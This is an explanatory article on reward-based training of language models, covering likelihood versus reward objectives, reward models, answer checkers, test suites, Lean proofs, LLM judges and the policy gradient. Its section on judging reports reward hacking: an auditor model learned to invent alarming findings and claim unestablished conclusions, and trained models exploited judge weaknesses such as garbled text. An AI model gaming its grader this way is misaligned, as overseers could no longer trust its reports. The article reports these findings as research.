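# Training language models on a reward signal instead of human-written targets

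## What does it mean to train a language model on a reward rather than on a target text?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes which text is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training sets through many small adjustments. Each adjustment improves some measure of success, and the choice of measure largely determines what the model learns.

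Developers usually train a language model by adjusting its parameters to raise the likelihood of a *target text*, which is the probability the model gives to a fixed output that most often comes from a person. When developers train on a *reward* instead, the model generates its own outputs, called *samples*. A *grader* gives each sample a number, the reward, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward. A grader can be a program that compares an answer with the correct one, a suite of software tests, or another neural network that predicts which output people would prefer. Training on a reward is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that had earlier produced strong backgammon and Go programs. Developers of chat assistants and coding agents now use both kinds of training on the same model.

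### Probabilities over tokens and over whole outputs

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes how developers build the list of tokens. They start from single characters, merge the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, and repeat until most common words have their own token. The list typically has tens of thousands of entries, but it can be longer. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives 250,624 entries for all but the smallest model.

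Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product with one factor per token:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an output of T tokens, y_t is its t-th token, y_{<t} is the output tokens before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters. π is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies the reinforcement learning terms to language models: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and a complete response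 is a trajectory, which many papers call a rollout.

A small example shows how the two kinds of training change such a distribution. Suppose the prompt is to compute 17 × 6, and the model has only four possible outputs, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| | Output | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "102" | 0.2 | yes |
| B | "100 + 2 = 102" | 0.1 | yes |
| C | "112" | 0.6 | no |
| D | "I don't know" | 0.1 | no |

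A person has supplied B as the target text.

### Log-loss and expected reward

Likelihood training lowers the *log-loss*, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the target text. B has probability 0.1, so its log-loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The loss would be zero if the model gave B a probability of 1.

Suppose the grader checks only the last number in the output and returns a reward of 1 if it is 102 and 0 otherwise. The *expected reward* is the average reward over the model's possible outputs, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Here it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3.

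| | Training on target texts | Training on a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | lower $L(\theta)$, the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y^{*} \mid x)$ over all pairs of prompt and target text in $\mathcal{D}$ | raise $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$ |
| Value for 17 × 6 | 2.30 | 0.3 |
| Best possible model | all probability on B | any split between A and B |

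In the left-hand formula, y* is a target text from a dataset 𝒟. Its log-probability is a sum over its tokens because the logarithm turns the product above into a sum. In the right-hand formula, y is a sample and r(x, y) is its reward. The important difference is that the target texts come from a dataset that stays the same throughout training, while the samples come from the model and change whenever its parameters change. As Baptista and colleagues point out, training on a reward therefore requires the model to generate new samples at every iteration, but training on target texts requires no generation.

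The two objectives score output A differently. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a model can make B more probable only by making something else less probable. The log-loss is the same whether that probability comes from the wrong answer "112" or the right answer "102", and at its minimum both have probability zero. Likelihood training therefore counts A as a mistake, while reward training counts it as a success and rewards it as much as B.

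### Two complaints against likelihood

Researchers argued for training on a reward before today's chat assistants existed. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small networks at Facebook to write headlines, translations and image captions, and raised two objections to the log-loss.

One was *exposure bias*. During likelihood training, the model predicts each token of the target text from the human-written tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens. In the example, training on B presents the beginnings "100", "100 +" and so on, but never "112", which the model produces in 60% of its own attempts. The target text therefore doesn't train the model on whether to correct that wrong number or defend it.

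Developers accept this mismatch because teacher forcing is computationally efficient and stable. *Controllable AI* (2026) explains that every human prefix is available in advance, so a computer can process all positions of a text in parallel. Training on the model's own continuations from the start would make the adjustments very noisy, because an untrained model's predictions are close to random.

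One compromise is to replace some of the human prefix with the model's own tokens and keep the human text as the target. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues of how this goes wrong, the target is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The target's fifth word is "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". A target text is a reliable guide to the next word only when the output so far matches it. Scoring the complete output avoids this problem because a grader can score whatever the model generated.

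The literature has not settled how much harm exposure bias does. According to the literature review in *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026), Schmidt questioned the size of the effect for open-ended text in 2019, and Arora and colleagues recast it in 2022 as the compounding of errors in imitation learning. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found a considerable drop in quality when an audio model had to continue from its own tokens, but noted experimental evidence that such errors may matter little for text. By contrast, *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured the disagreement between a larger model and a smaller one learning to imitate it, summed over tokens, on 1,000 held-out examples of more than 100 tokens each. The total was larger when the smaller model continued from its own text than when it continued from the reference text, and the gap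 widened with length.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) makes the strongest claim. It argues that training on target texts implicitly marks every earlier step as correct, so a model that makes a mistake will keep reasoning from it until the whole argument collapses. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not establish how often it operates, and the word "inevitably" overstates the case.

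Length probably explains part of the disagreement. Ranzato and colleagues limited captions to 15 words. If one token in a thousand is an error from which the model never recovers, 1.5% of captions that long will go wrong, compared with 63% of 1,000-token outputs. Models that sometimes correct their errors will fail less often.

The other complaint was that the log-loss is not the measure people care about. Researchers in 2015 judged translations by BLEU, which counts short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, and summaries by a similar count called ROUGE. The log-loss instead scores one word at a time. The 17 × 6 case shows the same mismatch. If all of C's probability moves to A, the model answers correctly nine times in ten instead of three, but B still has probability 0.1, so the log-loss is still 2.30.

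Ordinary training can't optimize BLEU directly because it requires calculating how the measure responds to a tiny change in the parameters. BLEU depends on a list of words, which can't change by tiny amounts. Reinforcement learning needs only the score of each sample, however that score is calculated. Ranzato and colleagues used it to train on BLEU and ROUGE, and their models scored one to three points higher than those trained on likelihood on all three tasks.

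### What the reward leaves open

A reward resolves both complaints, but it constrains only what the grader measures, which here is the last number. The target text B constrains every token, so it also determines the language, the notation, the length and the line of arithmetic before the answer. With the reward, an output that insults the user and ends in "102" receives a 1. So does a page of false reasoning that arrives at 102, or a correct answer in a language that the user cannot read.

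Likelihood training teaches many such properties without anyone listing them, because the texts people write already have them. A model trained on a reward will have them only if it had them beforehand and training happens not to disturb them, or if someone designed the grader to check for them. In return, the model is free to find answers that no author of target texts would have written, including better ones. Most disputes among researchers about reward training concern how valuable this freedom is and what happens to everything the grader does not measure.

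### On-policy data, pass rates and KL divergence

Training is *on-policy* when the text comes from the current model, and *off-policy* when it comes from anywhere else, such as a person, another model or a much older version of the same model. Training on target texts is off-policy, while maximising expected reward, as defined above, is on-policy. On-policy training doesn't require a grader's reward, however. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a pair of large open models, describes a final stage called on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates samples and learns to match the token probabilities of several teacher models on them. So when a reward-trained model differs from one that imitated target texts, the cause may be the reward or the on-policy text.

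The *pass rate* is the chance that a single sample is correct. With a reward of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for all others, it is the same number as the expected reward, 0.3 in the example. When an automatic check of correctness computes the reward, as here, researchers speak of a *verifiable reward*. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For a single prompt with pass rate p and independent samples it is

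$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a pass rate of 0.1 gives a pass@10 of about 0.65. A model can thus be unreliable on a problem and still solve it somewhere in a handful of attempts.

Published figures average over many problems, and the formula doesn't hold for those averages. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tested an NVIDIA model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks. Its average pass rate was 60.7%. If every task had that pass rate, the model would solve 94% of them within three attempts. The measured figure (pass@3) was 72.2%. The pass rate must therefore vary widely between tasks, with the model solving many of them nearly every time and many others almost never.

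*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

If a model initially chooses between two outputs with equal probability and training shifts the probabilities to 90/10, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them in this example gives 0.51 nats.

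The quantity appears in both kinds of training. Baptista and colleagues show that minimising the log-loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence of the data's distribution from the model's. The ideal result is a copy of the data, errors included: if a fifth of the texts give 17 × 6 as 112, the best model by this measure answers "112" a fifth of the time. In reward training the divergence usually comes in as a penalty. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and maximise

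$$J(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where β sets the price of moving away from it. A high β protects what the reward leaves open, and it also limits how far the model can go in pursuit of the reward.

### Where reward training comes in the pipeline

Training a useful language model on a reward starts with a model already trained on text, because a random model would almost never produce an output that scores well. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible ten-word sentences. Ranzato and colleagues tried starting from a random model and could not get training to converge in a reasonable time. On one of their datasets, likelihood training narrowed a good model's effective choice at each step from 10,000 words to about 50. A trained model can still face a smaller version of the same problem. If every sample fails, they all get the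 same score, which gives no reason to prefer one output to another. Verma (2026) lists a reward stuck at zero as the first symptom in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed training runs.

Reward training comes late, usually after supervised fine-tuning. In *pretraining*, which comes first and uses most of the computing power, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text (15.1 trillion tokens for the largest *K2-Horizon* model). This gives it broad knowledge but, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, doesn't ensure that it will follow an instruction. Many developers now add *midtraining*, which keeps the same objective but shifts to longer and more carefully chosen documents. *Supervised fine-tuning* then raises the likelihood of chosen target texts, typically good responses to prompts.

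The targets in these stages are no longer all human-written. The pretraining data for the K2-Horizon models, for example, include about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. This text still counts as target text here, because it is fixed in advance and training makes it more probable.

The order of the later stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes open models, records the order for the OLMo and Apertus families, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another conventional case. In the table, DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better.

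| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | supervised fine-tuning, DPO, verifiable rewards |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | supervised fine-tuning, reward training, DPO, a final alignment stage |
| Mellum2 | supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-V4 | supervised fine-tuning and then reward training for each of several specialist models, on-policy distillation into one model |
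| K2-Horizon 375B | midtraining, reward training of five specialist models, merging of their parameters, supervised fine-tuning |
| OLMo 3 7B "RL-Zero" | reward training directly on the base model |

K2-Horizon is a partial exception because it puts supervised fine-tuning at the end, where it repairs gaps such as unfamiliar formats for agent tasks. Its midtraining data already included instruction following and records of agents at work, in chat format, so the model had imitated a good deal of assistant-like behaviour before any grader scored it. Reward training also took only 4.7 of the 13.3 days that the developers spent on the stages after midtraining. OLMo 3's RL-Zero line is the better example of a model that skips supervised fine-tuning, and its developers released it alongside two lines that follow the more usual sequence.

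Training a model to imitate text for too long can reduce what it later gains from reward training. Singhal and colleagues cite several recent papers that found this effect after very long supervised fine-tuning, and they report seeing it in their own runs. They respond by moving much of the learning into midtraining and keeping supervised fine-tuning short.

These orders come from developers who publish them. The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that post-training and fine-tuning followed pretraining, but does not list the steps. It does include a review of the model's behavior in its reinforcement-learning environments.

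## Where does the reward come from, and what does each kind measure?

Since 2015, researchers have rewarded language models using counts of words shared with a reference text, predictions of what people prefer, automatic checks of correctness, and judgments from other language models. Each reward stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a translation reads well or a program works, and never matches it perfectly. The mismatch matters more in training than in testing, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, whether or not it is good.

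### Overlap with a reference text

Ranzato and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward for headlines. ROUGE-2 is the share of the two-word sequences in a human-written reference that also appear in the sample. One reference headline in their data, "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action", contains five such sequences. "Greece risks bankruptcy with radical action" has three of them and scores 0.6, although it means the opposite. "Athens could go bust unless it reforms" is a fair paraphrase but scores zero. For translations and captions, they used BLEU, which is roughly the share of the sample's sequences of one to four words that occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short.

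Both metrics need a human-written reference for every prompt, so human text still defines what a good output looks like.

MIXER starts from a model trained on likelihood. It first applies the reward to the last two or three words of each output, then extends it a few words at a time until it covers the whole output. The table compares MIXER with likelihood training and with the compromise that mixes some of the model's own words into the human-written prefix.

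| Task and metric | Likelihood | Own words as input, human targets | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

On translation, the compromise achieved most of the gain without any reward, so training on the model's own output may explain much of the improvement. On headlines, the compromise made results worse, and only training with the reward improved them.

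All these scores use the metrics that MIXER trained on. The headline model trained on ROUGE did worse than the likelihood model on BLEU, scoring 5.80 against 8.16, while training on BLEU gave 9.32. Since a gain on one count of shared words can come with a loss on a very similar count, such a gain is weak evidence that the headlines got better, and finding out whether they did requires asking readers.

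*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes using a reward to train the neural network behind Google's translation service. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, works badly on single sentences, so the reward was a variant called GLEU. It takes the lower of two shares: how much of the sample appears in the reference, and how much of the reference appears in the sample. On English to French, reward training raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, a record at the time. But when human raters scored 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6, they gave the system 4.46 before reward training and 4.44 after it, compared with 4.82 for human translators.

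The Google team offered three possible explanations: the sample was too small, the gain in BLEU was too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU doesn't track quality closely enough. The experiment doesn't show which is right, but the team had enough doubt to leave reward training out of its tests on production data.

BLEU can also fall while translations improve in some respects. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) reports on models trained to raise BLEURT, a neural network that scores a translation against a reference. On Japanese-to-English translation, BLEU dropped from 28.81 to 20.75. Human judges found that the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the meaning, but their judgments of adequacy were mixed, and there were only 50 comparisons per pair of models.

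### Reward models

A reward model scores an output without a reference text. It is a neural network, usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. It learns from comparisons, in which a person (a *labeler*) reads several outputs for the same prompt and picks the best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) chose comparisons because people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale.

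To turn choices into numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives output 1 a reward of 1.5 and output 2 a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, that a labeler will choose output 1. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and no difference gives 50%. The log-loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeler chooses output 1, and 1.31 if the labeler chooses output 2. Training lowers this loss over all the comparisons. The reward model itself therefore comes from likelihood training, with people's choices as the targets.

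The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing on its own. The size of a difference reflects how consistently labelers choose one output over another, which is not the same as how much better that output is. If a misspelling leads nine labelers in ten to choose the other output, the difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. If an invented fact leads only six in ten to do so, because the others don't notice it, the difference is about 0.4.

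Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred the results to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarization went less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because a copied sentence is usually accurate and quick to check. The preference the reward model learned was therefore not quite the one the researchers intended. On four-way comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, labelers agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%.

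In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked much more closely with their labelers, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. When comparing two summaries, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting reward to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on target texts.

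This was strong early evidence that training on a reward can make a model write better summaries than the ones it imitated, with two qualifications. The reward-trained models wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their preference scores by about five points. The human-written summaries were also only those Reddit users had written for their own posts. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the researchers lacked the resources to put as much into collecting good target summaries and test how well a model trained on them would do.

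The same study shows why overlap became less popular as a reward. On summaries from models trained on target texts, ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time. On summaries from the reward-trained model, it did no better than chance, while the reward models matched labelers' preferences 62% of the time. However, the reward models were biased toward longer summaries. When labelers made small edits that improved a summary while shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

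*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to many kinds of instructions and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote target responses for some 13,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A single ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Training on the reward then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

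In a cross-check, reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. Much of the model's remaining error reflects real disagreement between people, which a better network can't remove.

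The developers also told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing outputs for training. In the final tests, labelers were to put first truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about. So even a perfect model of the training labels would have measured something slightly different from the stated goal.

### Matching a known answer

If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compute the reward without predicting anyone's preferences. It finds the final answer in the sample, strips the formatting and checks whether the result equals a reference answer. The reference answer is a number or a formula, so the person who supplies it doesn't need to write out a solution. Verifiable rewards of this sort became the usual choice for mathematics after DeepSeek used them in 2025 to train R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model.

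Such checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of four datasets. A checker may fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or 0.5π with 90°. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down.

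Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning to find out why checkers fail. The four checkers tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, so "102" could pass where "102." did not. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on half of the cases.

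*TinyV* (2025) gives a different main cause: natural language in the model's answer or the reference. The two findings are compatible, because Xin's rewrites are artificial and real models don't add stray line breaks at the same rate. Xin's percentages therefore measure how fragile a checker is, not how often it errs in a training run.

One of Xin's checkers also accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, which is sensible for decimals but means that 10,001 passes when the answer is 10,000. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the true value was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the true value was 10,000 or more. An average error rate would not show this pattern.

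A model can still learn when its checker wrongly rejects many correct answers. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary checker, and it averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests. Adding a second grader to recover wrongly rejected answers raised the average to 57.3%. On a set of general science questions, the ordinary checker accepted only 47% of correct answers, but the model trained with it scored just 3.6 points lower than the one trained with both graders. Part of what the model learns is presumably how to write answers that the checker can read.

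### Running tests

For code, the grader runs tests. Each test calls the program with an input and compares the result with the expected one, so a test suite measures correct behaviour only on the cases it includes. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, the tests come from the software projects. *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls such tests necessary but insufficient. Some never run the code that the repair changed, and others run it without checking the behaviour that matters.

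*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task about how a curve-fitting function handles missing data. The test only tried data in which both variables had missing values, so an incorrect repair by an IBM agent passed. Citing earlier work, the paper reports that agents can pass 5.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the problem. Rajan (2026), whose result Xin cites, found that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks accept an incorrect repair. The higher figure is probably more relevant to using the tests as a reward, because training amounts to a long search for outputs that pass and may reach errors that no agent has made so far.

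Tests also reject good work, usually because they check for a detail that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that three expert engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks in 2024, and that 500 were kept for the benchmark. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. According to Useful Machines' *SWE-bench Verified benchmark ceiling*, 59.4% of these had material faults in the tests or the description. That rate will be higher than in a random sample, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. Even so, it implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty despite the earlier review.

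OpenAI then recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, but has since withdrawn that advice too. An audit found roughly 30% of the set's tasks flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models went from passing 23.3% of the public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are flawed, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the flawed ones.

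All these figures are for benchmarks, which many outsiders have examined. A training set that a developer builds the same way is unlikely to be cleaner.

### Checking proofs

The most exact graders check formal proofs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is code, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An invalid proof can pass only if that program has a bug.

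*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built on this basis. Its design follows AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, and its reward depended on whether Lean accepted its proofs. Nobody had to supply example proofs for these problems, and a lucky guess at the final answer earned nothing, although it would have passed a checker that looks only at answers. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

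Lean can verify that a proof proves a formal statement, but someone has to write that statement, and it may not match the original problem. For instance, subtracting natural numbers in Lean gives 3 − 5 = 0, so a careless translation can make a hard problem trivial or false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks over five collections of Lean problems and flagged 4,833 possible faults.

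Such faults matter a great deal to a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true, but they probably matter less in training, because a model that gives a valid proof of the wrong theorem has still practiced proving theorems. Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is readable or illuminating.

### Judging models and outcomes in an environment

Most tasks have no reference answer or formal statement. For these, developers increasingly use another language model as a judge. The judge reads the sample, often together with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A rubric for a history essay might give points for dating an event correctly and for dealing with contrary evidence. The reward is then a substitute for a careful expert's opinion, and its quality depends on both the judge and the rubric.

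In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the second grader was a small judge that ruled on answers the ordinary checker had rejected. They also trained a judge for this job, and in advance tests it recognised more correct answers than the untrained version. But it worked less well as a reward. The model trained with it peaked at 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for the untrained judge, because the model found patterns that the trained judge wrongly accepted. When the researchers probed for such weaknesses, empty characters and garbled text fooled every judge that wrote out its reasoning before deciding. Judges that only returned a verdict were much more resistant. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and larger judges may be harder to fool. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how reliable it will be once a model is training against it.

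For agents, which are models that act over many steps with software tools, the reward can come from the final state of their environment. A grader for a booking agent might check that the database contains the right reservation. This check looks as objective as a unit test, but like a unit test it covers only the result, so it would miss a second reservation that the agent made and then cancelled along the way.

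*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), which Anthropic published in October 2026, compares several rewards on one such task, investigating other models for unwanted behaviour. The model trained as the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In most experiments, the researchers planted a hidden behaviour in the instructions of the model under investigation, so they knew what there was to find.

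The first two rewards were *pointwise*, meaning that they scored each investigation on its own. One measured how concerning the auditor's findings were on ordinary models with no planted behaviour, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. The other was a yes-or-no reward on models with a planted behaviour, and the auditor learned to announce conclusions it had not established. Both are examples of reward hacking, because the reward went up without the auditing getting better.

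The researchers then switched to a *pairwise* reward, for which a judge reads two investigations of the same model in the same scenario and decides which is better. This worked better than the pointwise rewards. The best auditor was trained on batches in which half the models had nothing to find. Its score for audit quality reached 72.7, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. It came to run controlled experiments, varying one scenario after another, whereas the auditors trained on pointwise rewards had pressed the models they were investigating for confessions.

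Part of the advantage may come from the comparison itself. A judge that sees two reports on the same subject can check which one has the evidence, while a single dramatic report gives it little to compare against. Ziegler and colleagues similarly found that people were better at choosing than at scoring. The yes-or-no reward is a closer match for the pairwise reward than the concerningness reward is, because both used planted behaviours, whereas the concerningness reward also used different subjects. Rosu and Wang still needed the innocent models to keep false alarms down, so comparison alone was not enough. This was also a single study of a single task, so it can't show how far the advantage extends.

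A judge's errors are harder to measure than an answer checker's. Huang and colleagues could count mistakes because each problem had a right answer. For an essay or an investigation, the only standard is other people's opinions, and InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other in more than a quarter of cases. Once a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, it is hard to tell whether the judge or the person is wrong in the remaining cases.

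### What people still decide

All of these graders still depend on people. Someone writes the reference translations, ranks the outputs, picks the problems and their answers, writes the tests, states the theorem or drafts the rubric. Rosu and Wang decided which behaviours to plant and how many subjects to leave without one, though they wrote no example investigations for their auditor to copy. Models now do some of this work, such as translating problems into Lean, but people choose which model to use.

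People therefore decide how to measure outputs instead of writing them. This saves much labour, because one rubric or checker can grade millions of samples, and a person can often recognise a good output without being able to write one. But a mistake in the measure can affect many prompts, whereas a wrong target text misleads the model about only one. A single setting in Xin's checker, the tolerance, gives full marks to wrong answers on every problem whose answer is 10,000 or more.

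## How does a score change the model?

A grader returns one number for a sample, but the model has billions of parameters. Raising the average score requires the *gradient*, a list of how fast the average changes as each parameter increases. With a target text, software can compute the gradient of the text's log-probability by working backwards through the network, because the log-probability of a fixed text changes smoothly with the parameters.

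That method fails for a reward, as it does for BLEU, because neither the sampled text nor its score changes smoothly with the parameters.

### Deriving the policy gradient

The solution is to look at the probabilities of the outputs instead of the outputs themselves. For a single prompt, the expected reward is a sum over every text the model could produce:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

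The output "102" earns a reward of 1 whatever the parameters are. Only its probability depends on them, so the rewards stay in the gradient as constants:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can add up a term for every possible text. Sampling can estimate a sum like this, but only if each term contains the probability of its output, as an average does. A rule from calculus supplies that factor. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives

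$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The gradient of the expected reward is the average, over the model's samples, of each sample's reward times the gradient of its log-probability. A program can estimate it by generating some samples, computing this product for each one, and taking the mean. This doesn't require the derivative of the reward.

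*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) worked this out for small networks whose units fire at random. Williams called the method REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. The paper also covers networks that act over many steps and get one reward at the end, which is the case that matters for language models.

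REINFORCE and supervised fine-tuning both use the gradient of the log-probability. Each REINFORCE update is therefore a supervised update in which the model's own sample replaces the target text and the score sets the size of the step. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) writes its training loss this way, multiplying the log-loss of each sample by a weight. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, puts supervised fine-tuning and several reinforcement learning methods into one formula. The methods differ in where the text comes from and in the coefficient that multiplies the gradient. This coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but in reward training it can also be negative, which makes the sample less probable.

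### The example with four logits

The last layer of a language model produces *logits*, which are numbers of any size that the softmax function turns into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A real model has a logit for every token on its list at every step. For 17 × 6, it is simpler to give each of the four outputs a single logit. When the logit of output i rises slightly, the log-probability of i rises at the rate 1 − p_i, and the log-probability of every other output falls at the rate p_i. Putting these rates into the policy gradient gives

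$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The expected reward J is 0.3, so an output's logit rises if its reward is above 0.3 and falls otherwise.

| | Output | Probability | Reward | Gradient of expected reward | Gradient of log-likelihood of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "102" | 0.2 | 1 | +0.14 | −0.2 |
| B | "100 + 2 = 102" | 0.1 | 1 | +0.07 | +0.9 |
| C | "112" | 0.6 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.6 |
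| D | "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.1 |

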